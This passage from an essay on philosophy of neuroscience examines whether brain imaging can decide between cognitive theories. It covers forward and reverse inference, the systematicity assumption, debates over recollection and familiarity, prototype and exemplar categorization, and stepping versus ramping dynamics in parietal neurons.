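Henson and colleagues had already suggested an explanation that did not require a second kind of memory. People may check what they have retrieved (psychologists call this monitoring) more carefully when they are unsure. In the earlier illustration, with cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5, words that receive a Know answer are at most 1 above the cut-off for "old", while words that receive a Remember answer are further above it. People should therefore be less sure of Know answers and check them more, even if there is only one kind of memory.

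The group tested this explanation in *Confidence in recognition memory for words* (2000). Twelve volunteers judged whether words were old or new and reported high or low confidence in each judgment. If the frontal activity reflected memory strength, it should change steadily from confident "new" through the two unsure answers to confident "old". If it reflected monitoring, it should be greatest for the unsure answers, whether "old" or "new". The second prediction was correct. Posterior cingulate activity was greatest for confident "old" answers, as expected if it reflected recollection or memory strength.

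Coltheart used this work against Henson's example. If people engage in monitoring when they are unsure but not when they are confident, a single-process theorist also expects different activity for Remember and Know. Both theories then predict the result, so the scans can't be used to decide between them.

Henson replied that this was a new theory. It contains two processes, although only one is a memory process. A single-process theorist might make this kind of extension to explain the scans.

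Coltheart was right that the 1999 scans do not show that there are two kinds of memory, which was the question in dispute. But the scans did change which single-process theory was worth defending. Suppose, with invented figures, that informed people had given a 50% chance to two memory processes, 40% to one memory process without monitoring, and 10% to one memory process with monitoring, and that the 1999 pattern had a 60% chance of appearing under the first and third theories and a 10% chance under the second. After the study, the three probabilities would be 75%, 10% and 15%. The single-process theory with monitoring would now be more probable than the one without it. The pattern was equally likely under the monitoring theory and the dual-process theory, so the study gives no reason to prefer either of those two.

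### Looking for two kinds of memory

To separate the remaining theories, researchers needed differences between regions that respond to memory and not to the decision. Henson cited two later studies. Henson and colleagues (2003) linked familiarity to a decrease in perirhinal cortex activity that did not seem to depend on factors such as confidence. Yonelinas and colleagues (2005) linked recollection to increased activity in the hippocampus, posterior cingulate and inferior parietal cortex. Henson concluded that the evidence still favoured two memory processes, even over a single-process theory with monitoring.

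By Henson's own criteria, the contrast between recollection and familiarity needs careful interpretation, because a single quantity could lower activity in the perirhinal cortex and raise it in the hippocampus. Showing that only recollected words activate the hippocampus would not establish separate processes either, since the hippocampus might respond to any memory above a certain strength. Kwon and colleagues describe a related problem in studies of the brain's electrical responses, which usually measure recollection by subtracting the response to Know words from the response to Remember words. People tend to be highly confident about what they recollect, while their confidence in familiar words varies, so the subtraction may partly compare confident answers with less confident ones. Some studies therefore match Remember and Know answers for confidence. Comparisons that control for memory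 strength have also found signs of familiarity in the hippocampus.

*Recollection, familiarity, and content-sensitivity in lateral parietal cortex* used a more telling design, in which participants could either answer Remember or rate their confidence that an item was old on a four-point scale. Part of the left parietal cortex responded more to Remember than to the four ratings, even after the analysis excluded voxels whose activity rose with confidence. The study also found parietal activity that tracked familiarity but did not change in only one direction from the lowest rating through to Remember, whereas a general signal of memory strength should. This pattern comes closer to a reversed association than the contrast between the perirhinal cortex and the hippocampus does. A single-process theorist could still try to attribute the familiarity activity to the decision, as with the frontal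 cortex, but would then have to explain why deciding should produce that pattern.

The choice between one memory process and two may be partly false. Henson pointed out that signal detection theory, from which the single-process theory takes its cut-offs, is a theory of how people make decisions. People might retrieve two kinds of information and combine them into one strength before they answer. Wixted and Mickes proposed a model like this in 2010. If it is right, behaviour can seem to depend on a single scale even though two memory processes contribute to it. Recordings would then have an advantage over behavioural data, because they can pick up activity from before the two kinds of information are combined.

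Imaging evidence has led some theorists to accept a distinction between recollection and familiarity that their theory did not need. ACT-R, a general computational theory of cognition, does not distinguish the two. *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory*, which maps ACT-R's memory system onto the brain, accepts that extensive imaging evidence points to different circuits for them and concludes that its mapping describes only recollection. This is a modest concession about what the mapping covers.

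The many imaging studies of recollection provide less evidence for it than their number suggests, though. Wixted and Mickes (2013), in *On the Relationship Between fMRI and Theories of Cognition*, argue that fMRI can inform a cognitive theory when an experiment tests one of the theory's predictions. In many studies, researchers instead try to find out what a brain region contributes to cognition. They rely on a cognitive theory to interpret the activity, so their interpretation is only as valid as that theory. If they label the difference in activity between Remember and Know responses "recollection" and then report where they found it, they have assumed the dual-process theory and can't also count the result as support for it.

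On balance, the recordings support two memory signals rather than one, and Henson thought the electrical recordings provided the stronger evidence. The dispute is not settled, because researchers still disagree about whether the hippocampus serves only recollection, and a Remember or Know answer is an imperfect indicator of the process that produced it.

Henson expects something close to this untidy history when theories compete by accumulating support. He gives behaviour, brain damage and imaging equal standing as evidence, also counts simplicity, and thinks the most successful theories will probably be those that explain both behaviour and scans. But he considers an alternative explanation valid only if it is specific enough for a further experiment to distinguish it from the original. The monitoring theory met this requirement because it predicted the results of the confidence study. The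 common complaint that one condition was "more difficult" usually fails it. The process under study may itself make people slower or less accurate, so critics need to explain how an experimenter could vary the difficulty while holding that process constant.

### Dissociations in an interconnected brain

Forward inference is a version of dissociation logic, which psychologists have long applied to behaviour and to patients with brain damage. By this logic, if two measures respond differently to the same change, they probably reflect separate processes. Henson worried more about this logic than about any of Coltheart's objections to particular studies.

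Henson identified four assumptions that psychologists tend to make, often without stating them. The first is that behaviour breaks down into component processes. The second is that an experimenter or an injury can alter one component independently of the others. The third is that altering one leaves the basic working of the others intact. The fourth is that information flows through the components in one direction, from stimulus to response. Henson was willing to assume the first two because he thought cognitive psychology could hardly make progress without them. He found the last two harder to accept because brain regions have dense connections that run in both directions.

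Van Orden and Paap (1997) rejected the assumption that the brain has separable components. They proposed that every component affects every other, so a change aimed at one alters them all. On their view, researchers find separate components only because they assumed them from the start. Henson answered that experiments have worked on other complicated systems. Physicists confirmed Newton's laws by removing complications, for example by dropping objects in a vacuum, and biologists began to understand the cell by isolating its parts. He thought cognitive psychology should be judged by whether it converges on successful theories, but admitted he had difficulty reconciling the biology of the brain with the assumptions behind his experiments. Van Orden and Paap's objection applies equally to behavioural and patient studies, so it gives no special reason to distrust scans.

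In 2011 Henson worked out how much less a forward inference can establish when regions influence one another. Two regions that carry out the same process can still show a perfect reversed association if they receive their input from different places. With the values from the crossover pattern, one might receive 0, 1 and 2 in the three conditions and the other 0, 2 and 1, and each might simply pass on what it receives. The researcher can then conclude only that at least two processes exist somewhere in these regions or earlier in the chain. Recording from the earlier regions could locate the difference, if the scanner can detect their activity. If signals also travel backwards, the two processes could be anywhere in the network, and even recordings from every region would not locate them.

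The weaker conclusion can still favour one theory over a rival that allows only one process to respond to the experimental change. It is less useful in the memory dispute, where both remaining theories contain two processes and disagree about whether both are memory processes. A difference that began in monitoring could spread to the hippocampus and perirhinal cortex and look there like a difference between two kinds of memory. Henson suspected that researchers studying how processes interact would have to build explicit models of the network that differ in which connections the experiment affects, and compare how well they account for the recordings.

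## The assumption that links mental functions to brain regions

A forward inference would fail if one process could use different regions for Remember and Know answers, even if the brain's regions hardly influenced one another. Henson rules this out by assuming weak systematicity, which means that a process uses the same regions within one experiment. Under strong systematicity, each process has its own network of regions, which no other process uses.

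The weak form allows a region to serve many processes, two processes to share all their tissue, and a process to use different regions in different experiments. It lets a researcher infer only that different patterns of activity reflect different processes. A researcher needs the strong form to be sure that the same pattern reflects the same process, or that activity in the hippocampus reflects recollection. Research on artificial networks relies on a comparable assumption, the alignment map, which pairs a network's internal states with the variables of an algorithm.

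Henson suspects that imaging alone could never validate systematicity. He treats it as a working assumption and would judge it by the success of imaging research as a whole. That test is hard to apply while people disagree about whether the research has succeeded, which is the question Coltheart asked.

### From a region to a process

Reverse inference usually begins when researchers find activity in a region they had made no prediction about. They recall that earlier studies found the region active when people did X, and conclude that their own participants were doing X. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) describes a study in which the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, was active when people punished someone who had cheated them. Because other studies had linked the striatum to reward, the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is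 rewarding. This is not a valid deduction, since the striatum might also be active for other reasons.

Poldrack therefore treats reverse inference as a matter of probability and applies Bayes' theorem:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) ÷ P(activity)

The term on the left is the probability that people engaged the process, given activity in the region. P(process) is the probability, before anyone looked at the scan, that they engaged it. P(activity) is the probability of activity in the region whether or not they engaged the process. If many other processes activate the region, P(activity) is high, and activity there is only weak evidence that people engaged the process.

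Poldrack tested how strongly activity in one brain region indicates a mental process by searching BrainMap, a database of imaging results, for activity in part of Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with language. Of 869 experimental comparisons involving language, 166 (19.1%) reported activity in a 20-millimetre cube there, as did 199 (8.5%) of the 2,353 other comparisons. The likelihood ratio is about 2.3, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a task engaged language should raise that to 69% after seeing the activity. Researchers usually make reverse inferences about processes their task was not designed to engage, so they should often start with a lower probability. If they start at 20%, the same activity raises the probability only to 36%.

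Smaller regions gave better evidence. The ratio was 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre one. The region researchers often call Broca's area is about the size of a 28-millimetre cube. The database also sorted studies into categories as broad as "language", whereas cognitive theories disagree about much more specific processes.

The philosopher Edouard Machery has defended reverse inference as a way to compare hypotheses. Researchers ask how probable the activity is under each of two hypotheses, and need no starting probability for either. It also matters less how many other processes activate the region. Suppose a region is active in 60% of tasks that engage process A, 10% of tasks that engage process B, and 60% of tasks that engage any of a dozen other processes. If any of these processes might have caused the activity, it is poor evidence that people engaged A. But if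 two theories disagree only about whether a task engages A or B, the activity favours A by 6 to 1.

Machery's version suits disputes between named theories, but the activity has to be more probable under one theory than the other. Page, in *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?*, criticises one of Henson's examples on this point. Some psychologists think people remember the order of a list by linking each item to an internal timing signal. Henson had found that a left premotor region was more active when participants had to remember a list's order, and less active when the list came in groups. He took this to fit a timing signal, and cited evidence that the region is active during sequences of finger movements and that patients with damage there have trouble reproducing rhythms. Page replied that all this fits equally well with theories in which people store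 each item's position without any timing. The rhythm finding may favour timing slightly, but the other findings are about equally probable under both kinds of theory.

Forward inference requires some reverse inference. Henson points out that a researcher who says a second experiment replicated a pattern of activity is treating activity in the same regions as a sign of the same processes.

### Different tones in different tissue

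Page's main counterexample to weak systematicity is the tonotopic map. In the auditory cortex, low tones activate one place and high tones another, in a fairly orderly arrangement. Yet the brain seems to perform the same function in both cases, detecting a frequency.

The example can meet even Henson's strictest criteria for a qualitative difference. Suppose that, compared with silence, a low tone produces a response of 2 in the low-tone region and 1 in the high-tone region, and a high tone produces the reverse. Both regions respond to both tones, and the responses cross over. Someone making a forward inference would then conclude that there are two processes, although most psychologists would see only one.

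Henson had answered that detecting high frequencies and detecting low frequencies can count as different functions. Page thought this saved the inference but made the scan unnecessary, because the two conditions would then differ in function by definition. He also expected that, as scanners improved, researchers would eventually have to posit a new function for every pair of stimuli that people can tell apart.

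A better reply comes from Henson's rule that the conditions should differ only in the process under dispute. To test whether judging pitch and judging loudness engage different processes, an experimenter can play the same tones in both conditions. Because the tones are the same, the mapping from processes to brain regions should not by itself create a difference between the conditions. The experimenter has to assume that a process operating on the same material uses the same regions throughout one experiment, which is a narrower assumption than weak systematicity.

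This reply works less well for Remember and Know answers, because the participants' answers determine which words go into which condition. If words that are easy to picture receive more Remember answers, some of the difference in activity might come from the words rather than from how people retrieved them. The reply also depends on being able to distinguish a process from the material it works on. Henson lists the meaning of "cognitive process" as an open question and gives selective attention as a difficult case. Attending to the left and attending to the right might be one process applied to two places, or two processes.

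### Activity that does no work

A region can also be active without contributing to the task. Hearing "run" may activate areas involved in movement, and hearing "rough" may activate areas involved in touch. Page takes this example from Pulvermüller (1999) and points out that nobody would conclude that people look up the two words in memory by different processes. The extra activity could simply be a result of having recognised the word.

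By-products like these don't violate weak systematicity, since different processes are going on, but those may not be the processes the theories are about. Page shows that this matters for Henson's main example. Donaldson (1996), a leading single-process theorist, accepted that people recollect details and wrote that denying it "would be silly". He denied only that the choice between Remember and Know captures the difference between recollective memory and other memory. On this view, even a scan that clearly detected recollection would not refute the theory, because the theory is about how people choose their answers.

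The fMRI signal makes it harder to rule out that a region's activity is a by-product. Page cites Logothetis and colleagues (2001), who recorded the signal and neural activity together and concluded that the signal mainly reflects a region's input and internal processing, not its output. A region might therefore look active while sending nothing that affects behaviour, or while other regions are suppressing it.

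Researchers can rule this out with an intervention, but not with a recording alone. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, they apply magnetic pulses through the skull to disturb a patch of cortex briefly. If disturbing the movement areas leaves people just as fast and accurate at recognising "run", the activity there was probably a by-product. If it makes them slower, the areas probably contribute, unless the pulses also affected neighbouring tissue. Henson accepts that such data, and data from patients, may be better than imaging for testing systematicity. In *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, Machery argues that inferences like Henson's, from function to structure, are less secure than inferences from dissociations in patients.

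### One function in two places

Page also presents Henson with a dilemma about cases where two conditions activate different regions. If behaviour also differs qualitatively between the conditions, the scan seems superfluous, because a difference in behaviour already implies some difference in the brain. If behaviour does not differ, the scan seems to be excellent evidence that the brain can perform the same function in two places.

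The first half of the dilemma is weak. Two theories can agree that behaviour differs but disagree about how many processes produce the difference, as the memory theories do, so a scan could still help decide between them. The second half is more serious because it describes what weak systematicity rules out.

Page illustrates the possibility with the past tense. Some psychologists think people form "jumped" by applying a rule and retrieve "brought" from memory, while others think a single mechanism produces both. Joanisse and Seidenberg (1999) built a single-mechanism network, with one set of intermediate units connected to units for meaning and units for speech. Page imagines placing some of the intermediate units near the meaning units and others near the speech units, and having each group's learning depend more on the units it is near. The plan of connections would stay the same, but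 a scan of the network might show two regions and suggest two mechanisms.

But if the two groups learn different things, they may not carry out one function. One group might specialise in meaning and the other in sound, and a scan that separated them would then have detected a real functional difference. Whether this would count against the single-mechanism theory depends on what its supporters mean by a single mechanism, which a scan can't show.

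Roskies replies that the question is whether two regions are likely to perform the same function, not whether they could. She thinks that evolution and the brain's architecture make it more likely that different regions perform different computations. For example, people use different circuits when they first perform a movement task and after they have practised it, and she doubts that this would happen if both circuits performed the same computations. Her inference seems reasonable, but it is uncertain. In *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, Figdor argues that neuroscientists themselves have proposed an alternative to one-to-one mapping, a form of multiple realization in which several structures can perform the same function.

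### Whether behaviour would be enough

Page's last objection would apply even if weak systematicity were true. He argues that a theory predicts the result of a scan only if it specifies which neural parts carry out each step and how they are arranged in space. Few cognitive theories come close to specifying this much. Any theory that did would probably also make distinctive predictions about behaviour, so researchers could test it without a scanner. Page put the cost of scanning one participant for an hour at close to £1,000, about a hundred times what participants in ordinary experiments are paid.

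The objection requires too much of the theories. A forward inference needs only the prediction that two conditions will differ qualitatively. Even precise theories can predict the same behaviour. Townsend showed in 1972 that some fully specified serial and parallel models predict identical response times.

Page's point about cost still stands. Even if scans add information, researchers might get more evidence by spending the same money on a hundred times as many behavioural sessions. The extra sessions would help if the theories predict slightly different response times, but not if their predictions are identical.

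### Five ways the mapping could fail

Roskies reviews five ways of denying that function and structure correspond closely enough for imaging to inform psychology. They would do different kinds of damage:

| How the mapping could fail | Cost to forward inference | Cost to reverse inference |
|---|---|---|
| There is no systematic mapping | Total | Total |
| The mapping is too fine for scanners | Real differences go unseen, so finding none means little | Activity can't separate neighbouring processes |
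| Several functions share a region | Functions in the same region can look like one | Activity has several possible causes |
| Several regions perform one function | One function can look like two | Inactivity in one region doesn't show that the function is absent |
| The mapping is cognitively uninteresting | The conclusion may be true but doesn't bear on the dispute | The same |

Roskies thinks the first possibility is plainly false. Damage to a small part of the brain can disrupt one ability and leave others intact, which would be hard to explain if any tissue could do any job.

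The second claim is partly true. Even a cubic millimetre of brain tissue may well hold several specialised networks. But the brain is also organised at larger scales, and researchers can sometimes detect fine structure indirectly. Kamitani and Tong (2005) used activity in the visual cortex to work out which way the lines in an image were tilted, although the columns of cells that respond to different tilts are less than a millimetre wide. Roskies concedes that this relied on existing knowledge of how the visual cortex is organised, which researchers lack for most of cognition.

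Different mental functions also often share a brain region. Page discusses a study by Otten and colleagues (2001) in which participants judged either the meaning or the spelling of words. In both tasks, activity in the left medial temporal lobe was related to whether people later remembered a word, and the researchers took this as evidence for a single memory system. Page objected that the two tasks might have used different neurons in that region. Roskies describes a method that could help, called fMRI adaptation, in which researchers use one task to fatigue a group of neurons and then check whether the region responds less during a second task. A weaker response suggests that both tasks use the same neurons. The method can't separate two functions if every available task engages both.

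Redundancy, the fourth possibility, does the most harm to forward inference because it can make one process look like two. The primary visual cortex, for example, contains many similar units that analyse different parts of the visual field. Roskies points out that this duplication decreases at later stages of visual processing. It is still unclear how much duplication there is in the processes that cognitive psychologists study.

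The fifth possibility is that scanners detect real functions, but not ones that matter to psychologists. A thought experiment by Page seems to support this. A colleague sends you a list of the stages of word production, with the brain area for each. The next day the colleague apologises for misaligning the columns and sends a corrected list. Page says the correction would change nothing in your understanding of how people produce words.

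That is a good argument against being impressed by locations. It is a weaker argument against forward inference, where it doesn't matter which areas differ. If every stage has its own area, correcting the alignment doesn't change that. But if the corrected list assigned the same area to two stages that some theorists already suspected were one, their theory would become somewhat more probable. Roskies adds that functions range from whole tasks down to the operations of small groups of neurons, and that cognitive psychologists study more than one of these levels. A critic therefore has to argue, not assume, that everything scanners can separate is irrelevant.

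### How doubt dilutes the evidence

An earlier example showed that evidence can still favor one theory when there is some doubt about a bridging assumption. Roskies makes the general point that if two theories predict opposite results once the assumption is added, any credence in the assumption gives some reason to prefer the theory that predicted the observed result. A calculation with invented figures shows how strong that reason is.

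Suppose that if the assumption holds, a difference in activity has a probability of 0.9 under a two-process theory and 0.1 under a one-process theory. Finding the difference then gives a likelihood ratio of 9. Now suppose a researcher is only 60% confident in the assumption, and that if it fails, the difference has an even chance of appearing under either theory. The two probabilities become:

- Two processes: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74
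- One process: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26

The ratio falls from 9 to about 2.8. Starting from even odds, the researcher should give the two-process theory a probability of 74% instead of 90%. With 90% confidence in the assumption, the ratio would be 6.1, and with 30% it would be 1.6. The ratio reaches 1 only when confidence reaches zero, so imaging is relevant as long as the assumption has some chance of being true.

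Settling a dispute takes much stronger evidence, and repeating the experiment doesn't remove doubt about the assumption. If one process uses two regions, it will probably do so again in the next study. With enough replications to remove all the noise, if the assumption holds, the difference is certain under the two-process theory and impossible under its rival. If the assumption fails, there is still an even chance under either theory that the replications consistently show the difference. At 60% confidence in the assumption, the probability of a consistent difference is therefore 0.8 under the two-process theory and 0.2 under its rival. The ratio is 4, and more replications can't raise it. A ratio of 20 would require slightly more than 90% confidence in the assumption, and a ratio of 100 would require about 98%.

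Better experimental design can raise the limit. The 50% chance in the calculation covers all the ways a difference could appear without a second process, such as through the tonotopic map when the tones are not matched. If careful matching reduces that chance to 10%, the limit at 60% confidence rises from 4 to 16.

Roskies suggests that researchers could combine imaging, patient and physiological data to estimate how likely any two areas are to share a function, which would give them a better basis for confidence than general impressions. Researchers can also look for evidence that depends on different assumptions. If a scan, a study of patients and a set of response times each favoured the same theory by 2.8 to 1, together they would favour it by more than 20 to 1, provided that the assumptions behind them were unlikely to fail together.

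## What brain recordings have done for rival theories

Recordings are most useful in disputes that behaviour can't settle. Many of these disputes involve model mimicry, in which theories that propose different processes predict the same behaviour. *Using fMRI to Constrain Theories of Cognition* argues that mimicry often stalls debates about how many processes exist and how they interact, and that imaging can help by adding measurements that the theories must also fit.

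### How different processes can produce the same behaviour

James Townsend's work on serial and parallel processing, which began in the early 1970s, contains some of the clearest examples. Suppose someone has to identify two letters. In a serial model, they identify one and then the other, taking 100 milliseconds on average for each. In a parallel model, they work on both at once, splitting a fixed capacity equally between them. Each letter would take 200 milliseconds on average at half capacity, but when one is finished, the other gets the full capacity.

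Suppose also that the chance of finishing a letter in the next millisecond stays the same however long the person has been working on it. Then the parallel model predicts that the person finishes the first letter after 100 milliseconds on average, because either of the two could be first. The second takes another 100 on average, because it now has the full capacity and the work already done on it doesn't change its chance of finishing. If people in the serial model start with either letter at random, the two models predict the same distribution of times for both letters, so more data from this experiment could never separate them. Townsend and others later designed other experiments that separate large classes of serial and parallel models.

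John Anderson argued more broadly in *Arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1978) that behaviour could not settle whether mental images are stored as pictures or descriptions, but allowed that physiological data might. When people judge whether two drawings show the same object, they take longer the more one drawing is rotated relative to the other. Some psychologists inferred that people rotate something like a picture in their minds. Others thought that the mind stores sentence-like descriptions. Anderson pointed out that a description theory predicts the same times if people update the described orientation in small steps. More generally, if the two formats preserve the same distinctions, a theorist can match any process on pictures with a process on descriptions that has the same effect. Critics replied that some of the matching processes would have to be implausibly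 fast or complicated.

Recordings seem to have made a difference here. Only one of the 13 controversies in Greenwald's review was clearly resolved, and for that one Mather and colleagues cite two studies of mental rotation by Stephen Kosslyn and his co-workers. One of these used magnetic stimulation, which is an intervention, not a recording. "Resolved" also overstates the agreement, since Zenon Pylyshyn, the best-known defender of the description theory, was still arguing in 2003 that activity in map-like visual areas does not show that people think with pictures.

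### Using known regions as markers

Mather and colleagues list four questions that fMRI can help to answer: whether the brain has a region specialised for a given mental function, whether a task engages a given process, how distinct the brain's representations of different things are, and whether two tasks share mechanisms. The second question requires a reverse inference, which can be fairly safe if earlier work has shown that a region is highly selective for that process. The fourth is close to Henson's forward inference.

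Researchers have used brain recordings to test whether attention selects locations, features such as motion, or whole objects. O'Craven, Downing and Kanwisher (1999) showed participants a face transparently superimposed on a house, with one of the two moving, and sometimes asked them to attend to the motion. Separate brain regions respond strongly to faces, houses and motion, so the researchers could compare activity for each. If attention selects locations, attending to the motion should increase activity for the face and the house equally, because they are in the same place. If it selects features, only activity for motion should increase. If it selects objects, activity should also increase for whichever of the two was moving.

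The results matched the object theory. When participants attended to the motion of a house, activity increased in the region for houses as well as the region for motion, compared with activity for the face. None of the three theories mentioned the brain, so the study is good evidence against the claim that only theories about the brain can predict a scan. But a supporter of the feature theory could reply that people select the motion first and activity then spreads to the house region as a by-product. fMRI is too slow to rule this out.

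A study of working memory by Serences and colleagues (2009) addresses the third question. Participants saw a coloured pattern of stripes and had to remember either its colour or its tilt for 10 seconds. The researchers could work out the property that participants were trying to remember, but not the other one, from activity in the primary visual cortex during the delay. This counts against theories in which people hold such information only in a dedicated store, away from the areas that first process it. It doesn't refute theories in which such a store can send signals back to visual cortex.

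Scans can also suggest a theory that researchers then test with behavioural experiments. Several groups found that imagining the future engages the same networks as remembering the past. Older adults have impaired function in these networks, so researchers predicted that they would also have trouble imagining the future. Addis, Wong and Schacter (2008) found that older adults did imagine future events in less detail, and that those who gave fewer details about the future also gave fewer about the past. The decisive evidence was behavioural, but researchers might not have looked for it without the scans.

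### Theories of reasoning

*Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* (Heit, 2015) uses Henson's method to assess imaging research on reasoning. Researchers have run thousands of behavioural experiments on reasoning but have not agreed on a theory. One dispute concerns deduction (judging whether a conclusion must follow) and induction (judging whether it is probable). According to dual-process theories, people combine quick associations with slower analysis, in different proportions for the two tasks. According to single-process theories, people use the same mechanisms for both. For example, they might always estimate probabilities, or always build a mental model of the premises and search for counterexamples.

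Four imaging studies had compared the two tasks. In three of them, participants judged the same arguments and only the question changed. All four found somewhat different patterns of activity. Three found more activity in the left frontal cortex for induction, although not in quite the same places. Heit concluded that these results make a good case for dual-process theories.

That seems too favourable. By Henson's criteria, more activity in one region is not a qualitative difference, because greater use of a single process could cause it. Heit also warns that patterns can differ because people answer "yes" more often in one condition, and people usually accept more conclusions as probable than as certain. He and Caren Rotello had used signal detection theory to reinterpret imaging studies of conflicts between logic and prior belief that had seemed to show several reasoning processes.

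Other imaging studies of reasoning do even less to separate the theories. Some found that brain activity differed between abstract and concrete arguments, or between arguments that agree with people's beliefs and ones that don't. But single-process theories also have to explain why content affects reasoning, so they may predict a difference too. Many studies compared activity in the two hemispheres. They linked the left hemisphere with mental logic, a theory in which people apply rules to sentence-like representations, and the right with mental models, which are more spatial. The results were mixed, and clearer results might not have separated the theories either. Noveck and colleagues (2004) suggested that no supporter of mental logic had made any prediction about brain regions, and others noted that activity on the left could also fit mental models, since people need language to understand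 an argument.

Prado and colleagues (2010) did better by comparing two kinds of deduction. Arguments containing "if" produced more activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, and arguments about spatial relations produced more in a region towards the back of the right hemisphere. This counts against theories in which people use one mechanism for all deduction, but it doesn't favour any of the many theories with more than one mechanism over the others. To take account of every competing theory, Heit extends forward inference with Bayes' theorem, which Poldrack had applied to reverse inference.

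### Stored examples or an average

Heit thought combining imaging with mathematical models was a promising alternative, as in a study of how people sort things into categories. According to exemplar theories, people store the individual members of each category they have seen and compare a new object with all of them, whereas according to prototype theories they store an average or typical member of each category and compare the object with that. More than thirty years of behavioural research had not settled which kind of theory was right.

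The two theories can make the same prediction about how people will sort an object but differ on what happens in the mind as they do it. Suppose each object has four features, each of which can take an A form or a B form. Participants study three members of category A, each with three A features, and three members of category B, each with one A feature. Suppose the similarity between two objects is 1 if they are identical and halves with each feature that differs. The table compares one studied A object with a new object that has all four A features.

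| Object | Total similarity to the six stored examples | Total similarity to the two prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Studied, three A features | 2.06 | 0.63 |
| New, four A features | 1.88 | 1.06 |

Both theories predict that people will usually put the two objects in category A. But the exemplar theory predicts that the studied object will produce the stronger overall match with memory, while the prototype theory predicts that the new one will. A brain signal that followed the strength of the match could therefore distinguish between the theories.

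*Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation* (Mack, Preston and Love, 2013) looked for such a signal. Twenty participants learned to sort nine objects into two categories, seeing each object 20 times with feedback. They then sorted the same nine objects and seven new ones in the scanner, without feedback. The researchers fitted both models to each participant's behaviour during learning and used them to predict the choices in the scanner. For 19 of the 20 participants, neither model fitted those choices better than the other.

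The researchers then trained a program to estimate, from patterns of activity across the whole brain, how strongly each object matched memory according to each model. On scans not used in training, the estimates correlated more strongly with the exemplar model's values (0.67 on average) than with the prototype model's (0.46). In the main analysis, the exemplar model fitted brain activity better for 13 participants, the prototype model fitted better for one, and the two fitted equally well for six.

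A more flexible model can sometimes win a comparison like this even when it is wrong. To check for this, Mack and colleagues simulated brain activity from each model and ran the same analysis on it. The analysis identified the right model in both cases. On activity simulated from the exemplar model, the exemplar model scored 3.06 and the prototype model 0.07. On activity simulated from the prototype model, the prototype model scored 2.76 and the exemplar model 0.01.

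The study's bridging assumption is that a quantity people compute while deciding leaves a trace somewhere in the pattern of brain activity. This can hold whichever regions carry the trace, and whether or not other processes use them too, so the study avoids many of the doubts about systematicity. However, people might decide by comparing an object with a prototype and recall similar objects they had studied only as a by-product, which could make their brain activity resemble what the exemplar model predicts.

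The choice of categories is a bigger problem. Mack and colleagues used a standard set of objects, and J. David Smith and John Paul Minda had argued in 2000 that this set encourages people to memorise individual items. This would not be surprising, since there are nine objects and each appears 20 times. Mack and colleagues caution that their result holds only for the particular task, data and models they used.

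Later studies suggest that Mack and colleagues were right to be cautious. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* (Blank and Bayer, 2022) used dot patterns from a single category and found signs of both kinds of representation in visual areas. It also found prototype representations in parietal areas and exemplar representations in the hippocampus, whereas earlier work with two categories had located prototype representations in the hippocampus. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior* (2026), a study of concept learning in autistic adolescents, found four clusters of activity that followed a prototype model and only one that followed an exemplar model. The number of clusters doesn't measure how well each model accounts for activity across the whole brain, so this result doesn't directly contradict Mack and colleagues. But it now seems more likely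 that people can use both prototypes and exemplars, and the question is when they use each.

### Gradual or sudden decisions

A monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, only some of which move in the same direction, and looks left or right to report that direction. In the standard account, the monkey gradually accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches a bound. Recordings from the lateral intraparietal area, part of the parietal cortex, supported this account because the average firing of many neurons there ramps up before the monkey chooses one of the two directions.

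However, a neuron's average firing rate over many trials can rise gradually even if its rate doesn't do so in any single trial. Suppose the rate jumps from 10 to 30 spikes a second once in each of ten trials, at 100 milliseconds in one trial, 200 milliseconds in another, and so on up to a full second. The average then rises by 2 spikes a second every 100 milliseconds, although the neuron never fired at an intermediate rate.

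Latimer, Yates and colleagues compared two models of neural firing on individual trials in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (2015). In the ramping model, a neuron's firing rate drifts randomly, with a slope that depends on the strength of the motion, until it reaches an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate jumps once, up or down, at a random time. The researchers fitted both models to 40 neurons whose average activity ramped. The stepping model did better for 31 of them on a measure that rewards fit and penalises flexibility. The evidence was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6. The stepping model also explained changes in the variability of firing much better, and the direction of the inferred steps predicted the monkey's choice better than spike counts did.

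Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, replied that the comparison was biased against the ramping model. The dots moved for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, but the monkey probably used only about 70 to 300 milliseconds of the motion, and could have started at a different time on each trial. The stepping model allowed for variable timing, but the ramping model had to start at a fixed time. Short ramps that began at random times could therefore have looked like steps. They also pointed to simulations by Latimer's own group in which the method sometimes favoured stepping for data generated by a ramping process. The simulations by Mack and colleagues did not have this problem.

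Other experiments gave Shadlen and colleagues more direct evidence against steps. In one kind, monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each a separate piece of evidence for one choice. If a neuron steps only once, later shapes should affect its firing less, because it is more likely to have stepped already. But neurons responded in a graded way to shapes throughout the sequence.

Whether single neurons appeared to step or ramp depended partly on details that neither account had specified. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* used a more realistic description of how neurons produce spikes and still found that the stepping model fitted more neurons than the ramping model. It then extended the ramping model as well, and concluded that both steps and a nonlinear kind of ramp underlie the neurons' responses.

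A single neuron fires too few spikes on one trial for a precise estimate of its firing rate, so the next step was to record many neurons at once. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025) explains why this was hard. Researchers need many neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field, and in this brain area such neurons are not grouped together. New high-density probes made these recordings possible. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded 54 to 203 neurons at a time in two monkeys. The monkeys could respond whenever they were ready, so the researchers knew when each decision ended.

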